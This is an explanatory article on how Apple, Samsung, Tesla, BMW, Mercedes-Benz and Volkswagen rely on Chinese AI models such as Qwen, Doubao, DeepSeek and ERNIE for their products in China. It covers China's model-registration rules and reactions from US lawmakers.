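Apple's arrangement gives a Chinese company more data than Airbnb's does, because Alibaba has to process each request that a user sends to Qwen. But those Apple users are mostly in China, while Airbnb's use of Qwen affects people in the United States, which helps explain why a homeland security committee would investigate Airbnb first.

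Technology transfer is a bigger issue in the Microsoft deal than in Apple's, because ByteDance would get access to some of the best American models, whereas Apple mainly receives Qwen's answers. However, Apple may have shared technical knowledge with Alibaba during the reported joint training, and lawmakers would have good reason to ask about that.

Apple also has fewer alternatives than Airbnb. Airbnb can switch to an American model in the United States if it accepts a higher price or more work, but Apple cannot offer ChatGPT in mainland China. A rule against Qwen would probably leave Apple with another Chinese partner or no chatbot there.

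### What a Democratic House may change

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Moolenaar and Garbarino will then lose their chairmanships, and their successors will decide whether to pursue the recommendations or the questions to Microsoft. Each new House also has to renew the Select Committee.

The change may affect priorities more than the general attitude to China. The Select Committee's 2025 investigation of DeepSeek was bipartisan, and Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi released the results together, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report* (2025). Krishnamoorthi was also the harshest public critic of Apple's deal that year. But the November 2026 report came from two Republican chairmen, so Democrats have less reason to treat its recommendations as their own.

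Mahmood's testimony at an April 2026 hearing indicates that Ro Khanna had by then replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat. Khanna's California district includes Apple's headquarters. The committee's 2027 chair is not yet known, but a Democratic chair could demand the terms of Apple's agreement with Alibaba, including what Apple promised Chinese regulators.

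## How Samsung, Tesla and German carmakers supply AI in China

Foreign companies that sell phones and cars to Chinese consumers have fewer options than Airbnb, which could replace Qwen with an American model. Samsung, Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen all use American AI in other countries but have turned to Chinese developers for their AI features in China. Cases like these underlie the common claim that foreign firms there must rely on local models.

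### Samsung's many partners

Samsung put a Chinese model in its phones almost three years before Apple's planned release. The Galaxy S24, launched in January 2024, used Baidu's ERNIE model for call translation, summaries and text formatting on phones sold in mainland China, and Google's Gemini on phones sold elsewhere. TechNode (2024) attributed the difference to China's network filters, which block Google and ChatGPT. Deng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that ERNIE also powered Circle to Search, which lets users look up something on the screen by circling it.

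In *The Learning Curve, Part 4* (2024), an article about its Chinese research centres, Samsung named a second partner, Meitu, which is known for photo-editing apps. Samsung wrote that it wanted Mandarin speakers to have the same features as other users, although the technology behind them was very different. It also credited its partners' resources on Chinese dialects.

In July 2024 Samsung also added ByteDance's Doubao to the assistant on its Galaxy Z Fold6 and Flip6 folding phones, according to Pandaily's *New Samsung Galaxy Z Series Products Integrate the Doubao Large Model*. In February 2025 Samsung announced that the Galaxy S25 would use a model from Zhipu for voice and video calls with the assistant, AI search and control of phone functions, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Partners With Samsung to Integrate Agentic GLM* (2025).

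Samsung gave Baidu a larger role in 2024 than Alibaba has on iPhones, where Apple's own models handle most tasks. This undercuts a claim about Apple by Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at a Beijing university, who told Xinhua in October 2026 that a top global hardware maker was using a Chinese model as its main AI "backbone" in China for the first time.

### What Samsung registered in July 2026

When the regulator registered Samsung's Galaxy AI alongside Apple's service, it did not publish which features the registration covers or whose models Samsung uses.

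On the day of the notice, the Beijing start-up ModelBest announced that several Samsung flagship phones would carry its MiniCPM models, which are small enough to run on a phone. One recent version has 1.3 billion parameters and needs a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, according to Cheng, in *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*. ModelBest's exact role is undisclosed, but the timing suggests that the registered service may include its technology.

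Samsung may also have offered its own model in China. In November 2024 it launched a new version of its assistant, Bixby, on two phones sold only there, according to Android Authority's *Samsung quietly launches next-generation Bixby in this one market* (2024). A month later, Android Authority's *Galaxy S25 series could mark the global rollout* (2024) described the upgraded Bixby as running on Samsung's proprietary language model. If the Chinese version did too, Samsung offered the Chinese public a foreign model well before Apple.

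That is doubtful, because Android Authority was writing about the coming global release, and Samsung could have used another company's model in China. A year later, officials in Shanghai described models from Tesla and Volvo as the first from foreign companies to launch in China, according to MLex's *Tesla, Volvo in China's Shanghai roll out AI chatbots after registration* (2025). Their description would be wrong if Samsung had already launched one, though they may have overlooked an assistant built into a phone.

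### Doubao and DeepSeek in Tesla's cars

Tesla published its plan for China in August 2025 in the terms of use for its in-car voice assistant, *特斯拉车机语音助手使用条款* (2025). Doubao handles questions about the owner's manual and commands such as setting the temperature or starting navigation. DeepSeek Chat handles conversation, weather and news. The car reaches both models through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

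The terms list registration numbers for both models, which are registered in the Chinese developers' names. Tesla also states that it does not alter the AI's answers, so it leaves control of them to its suppliers. Users must agree not to enter anything that opposes the basic principles of China's constitution or harms the country's honour.

Tesla later registered services under its own name. In November 2025 Shanghai officials announced the registration of xBot, a chatbot in Tesla's phone app that answers questions about prices, test drives and charging stations. According to All About Industries, Chinese media reported that xBot also relied on ByteDance and DeepSeek. Jiemian News reported in *Tesla AI voice feature cleared for filing in Shanghai, rollout expected* that in April 2026 Tesla completed the filing of a voice system for its cars. This filing may have been only the simpler local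 recording for services that use an already registered model.

Tesla began rolling out Doubao on 31 July 2026 in a software update for the Model 3, Y, S and X. TechNode (2026) reported that Doubao is a separate app with four voices that lets users chat, ask for current information, hear stories, practise English or hold a debate.

DeepSeek's role is less clear. TechNode and Tesla's terms describe the same division of work, but Cheng writes in *Why Tesla chose ByteDance's Doubao for its AI push in China* that the update included only Doubao. Tesla may have dropped DeepSeek, or may use it in the voice assistant but not in the new app.

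### Why Tesla does not use Grok in China

Outside China, Tesla's cars use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Tesla's spring 2026 update let drivers activate Grok by saying "Hey Grok", according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with 'Hey Grok' and more*. In North America, Grok has gradually gained control of more of the car's functions.

Tesla has not publicly explained why it left Grok out of its Chinese cars. Outlook Business' *Tesla Rolls out China-Only In-Car AI* points to regulatory pressure and rules on keeping data in China. Caixin (2025) also cites competition from Chinese electric cars, which offer more advanced digital services.

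Cheng puts more weight on the product. Tesla's Chinese voice system could handle little beyond basic commands, while cars from Nio and Li Auto could hold a conversation. Doubao offered fast speech in Chinese, and Volcano Engine said more than seven million vehicles already used its technology. Tesla could catch up sooner by using Doubao than by adapting Grok to Chinese speech and habits.

These are good reasons to prefer Doubao, but regulation probably mattered more. Musk likes to develop AI in-house, and Tesla could have offered a weaker Grok at first and improved it, or offered both. Tesla was also unusually well placed to register a foreign model, because Musk could have told xAI to help answer questions about training data. But Grok would still have had to pass China's content tests, and it draws on posts from X, Musk's social network, which China blocks.

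Even with Doubao, Tesla took nearly a year to get from its agreement with ByteDance to the July update. Cheng writes that the companies spent that time on regulatory filings, testing and installation.

### BMW's agreements with Alibaba and DeepSeek

BMW and Alibaba agreed in March 2025 to put Qwen in the voice assistant of BMW's new electric cars made in China. The two companies had worked together since 2015 on cloud computing, manufacturing and voice control, according to Alibaba Group's *BMW and Alibaba Deepen Strategic Partnership in China* (2025). A driver could ask for a restaurant near a particular park that had parking and served light food for about 200 yuan a head, and the assistant would combine reviews with traffic data to find one.

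By the Beijing motor show in April 2026, BMW had three Qwen-based tools. One plans trips, another answers general questions, and a third explains the car's functions and warning lights, using more than 200,000 BMW service entries. They run through Alibaba's cloud and will appear first in the long-wheelbase iX3, then in the 7 Series, according to Alibaba Cloud's *BMW Group China and Alibaba Redefine the AI Voice Interaction*.

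BMW also uses DeepSeek, which it featured more prominently than Qwen in its announcement, *The Start of a New Era* (2026). According to the announcement, BMW's voice control relies on Amazon's technology in Europe and the United States, while in China it uses "a proprietary solution" developed with local partners such as DeepSeek. The solution may be BMW's own software, but the language models that BMW and Alibaba name are Chinese.

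BMW is the most open of the carmakers about its reasons. It wrote that its system can adapt to "different usage habits and regulatory frameworks", which covers both changes it chooses to make and those the law requires. Local teams develop about 70 percent of the Chinese version of its operating system and connect it to Chinese services such as the Amap navigation app.

### Mercedes-Benz's registered model

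Mercedes-Benz obtained its own registration but still depends on a Chinese model. It has worked with ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, since 2023, according to Gasgoo (2025). The partnership includes using ByteDance's language models in Mercedes cars in China, the Bangkok Post reported. On 23 September 2025 the companies announced a broader agreement that also covers driver assistance, marketing and customer service. They said the new electric CLA would be the first Mercedes with ByteDance's Doubao.

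That November, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology announced in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) that the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant had passed review by several national authorities. The bureau named a Mercedes subsidiary as the developer but added that the model used ByteDance's Skylark, now called Doubao. The assistant handles conversation, navigation and cabin controls, and the bureau expected it to serve 70,000 vehicles a year by 2026.

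Mercedes-Benz says that outside China, the CLA's assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4o with Microsoft's Bing search, and Google's Gemini for navigation questions. The same car sold in China has almost entirely different AI suppliers.

Mercedes-Benz has since added another Chinese partner. In March 2026 it announced an AI model developed with Tsinghua University and Zhipu for the back seat of the Mercedes-Maybach S-Class. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the model runs in the car and combines speech with images from the cabin cameras.

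### Volkswagen's locally trained model

Volkswagen's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC put two Chinese AI models in the Teramont Pro. DeepSeek provides reasoning and Baidu's ERNIE interprets what the driver wants, according to S&P Global. Audi, part of the Volkswagen group, works with ByteDance on Doubao, Digitimes reported in April 2026.

Volkswagen announced a broader plan that month to put an AI assistant in every model on its China platform from the second half of 2026. The assistant would use a language model trained in China and stored in the car. The system includes technology from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to *Volkswagen is adding AI voice assistants to its China-market cars this year* (Cabili, 2026). Gasgoo's *Volkswagen's Full-Domain AI Agents Expected to Launch in Second Half of Year* reports that Volkswagen wants the assistant to anticipate needs and carry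 out tasks across several of the car's systems.

Volkswagen's model, like Apple's, runs on the device. Apple says it built its models, while Volkswagen has not explained how much of its model comes from the three suppliers. In Europe, Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024 through the American software company Cerence.

### The six companies compared

| Firm | Product in China | Chinese partners | Own registration | Used outside China |
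|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple Intelligence | Alibaba, Baidu | Yes, including Apple's own models | Apple models built with Google; ChatGPT |
| Samsung | Galaxy AI and Bixby | Baidu, Meitu, ByteDance, Zhipu, ModelBest | Yes, but whose models is unclear | Gemini, Perplexity, Bixby |
| Tesla | In-car assistant and xBot | ByteDance, DeepSeek | Yes, reportedly using Chinese models | Grok |
| BMW | Intelligent Personal Assistant | Alibaba, DeepSeek | None known | Amazon Alexa+ |
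| Mercedes-Benz | Virtual Assistant | ByteDance, Zhipu | Yes, using ByteDance's model | GPT-4o, Bing, Gemini |
| Volkswagen | In-car assistants | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | None known | ChatGPT |

Samsung's entry for other countries reflects the Galaxy S26, described in Android Authority's *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has* (2026).

A company's name on the register is weak evidence that it built its own model. Mercedes-Benz has a registered model that runs on ByteDance's technology, and Tesla's registered chatbot reportedly does too. The evidence is stronger for Apple, which has also said that it built the models behind its service.

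### Whether the law requires Chinese models

Chinese rules steer companies towards registered AI models, though they do not ban foreign ones as such. No major American chatbot is known to be registered, so a company without its own model has little practical choice but to use a Chinese one.

Mercedes-Benz also could not carry ChatGPT over to China, because OpenAI does not offer it there. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance, so a foreign company might be able to buy access, but it would still need registration before offering the model to the Chinese public.

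None of the five companies clearly offers the Chinese public a model developed abroad. Samsung's Bixby is the most likely exception, but there is little evidence for it. Volvo doesn't count as an exception because its majority owner is Chinese.

### The faster route to approval

A service that directly calls a registered Chinese model can go through a simpler procedure instead of national review, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city guide.

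BMW's tools fit the simpler procedure well, since they call Qwen through Alibaba's cloud. The assistant described in Tesla's terms of use also fits, since the terms name the registered models it calls. Samsung probably used the same procedure for its early phones, which it launched long before its own service appeared on the national list.

Mercedes-Benz used ByteDance's model but still went through national review, perhaps because it had changed the model enough to count as a developer. Speed therefore explains less in its case, though starting from a registered model may still have made the review easier.

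### How much the companies chose freely

Foreign carmakers also had strong commercial reasons to work with Chinese developers. *German trio bets on Chinese tech to stay in race* (Li, 2025) describes the partnerships as an attempt to stop losing ground to local rivals. Chinese buyers increasingly expect cars that can hold a conversation, and an assistant is more useful if it works with local maps, restaurants and payment services. There is little public evidence that price mattered.

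The companies clearly had a choice among Chinese suppliers, since Samsung has used at least five and BMW and Volkswagen combine several, but this doesn't show that they were free to choose an American model. All five companies use American technology elsewhere. Keeping the same supplier in China would have saved them work, so at least one would probably have done so for some features if it could. None clearly has, which suggests that the barriers to foreign models mattered more than the companies' preferences.

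The balance differs between companies:

- **Samsung** had to replace Google because China blocks it, but it chose freely among Chinese developers.
- **Tesla** is the clearest case of regulatory pressure, because it had access to Grok and still used Doubao. Doubao's better Chinese speech made the decision easier.
- **BMW** probably had the strongest commercial reasons, given its ten years of work with Alibaba and its largely local software. The simpler approval procedure was a further advantage.
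- **Mercedes-Benz** could not easily bring its American suppliers to China. ByteDance offered a good replacement, though not a way around national review.
- **Volkswagen** seems to have acted mainly to compete with Chinese carmakers, and its decision to train a model locally goes beyond what quick approval would require.

These are judgements from the companies' behaviour and public statements. None has published the advice it received from regulators.

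### How Apple's own model changes the picture

Apple's registration shows that a foreign company can offer its own models to the Chinese public, so the claim that foreign firms must rely on local models is too broad. However, Alibaba reportedly supported the training of Apple's Chinese model. If Apple built that model on Qwen, its case would be more like that of Mercedes-Benz.

Regulators may also be more willing to accept foreign models for narrow tasks, though one company's registration is not enough to establish that. Apple's models mainly rewrite, translate and summarise material users already have, while Qwen answers broader questions. Chinese models also answer open questions at Tesla and BMW. Such answers are harder to keep within China's content rules than a shortened email.

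Few companies could copy Apple, which already had small models that run on its own chips and could wait seventeen months for registration. A carmaker that buys its assistant from OpenAI or Amazon, for example, has no model of its own to submit.

### American reactions

US officials questioned Apple about its deal in 2025, but coverage of the other companies' deals mentions no similar objections. Most of that coverage is short business news, which might have left them out. Washington also has less influence over Samsung and the German carmakers, because they are not American companies.

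Tesla is the closest comparison with Apple because it is also American and sends Chinese users' requests to a Chinese company's servers. Its deal raises less concern about technology transfer than Microsoft's plan to sell American AI to ByteDance, because Tesla gets AI from ByteDance rather than supplying it. The deal could still bring ByteDance revenue and prestige, which were among the benefits to Alibaba that worried Apple's critics.

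The companies' partners have attracted more attention in Washington than the deals. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, a month before Samsung announced its partnership with the company. All five foreign firms have used technology from at least one of the six Chinese developers that US agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. Further US measures against those developers could therefore affect South Korean phones and German cars as well as Apple's iPhones.
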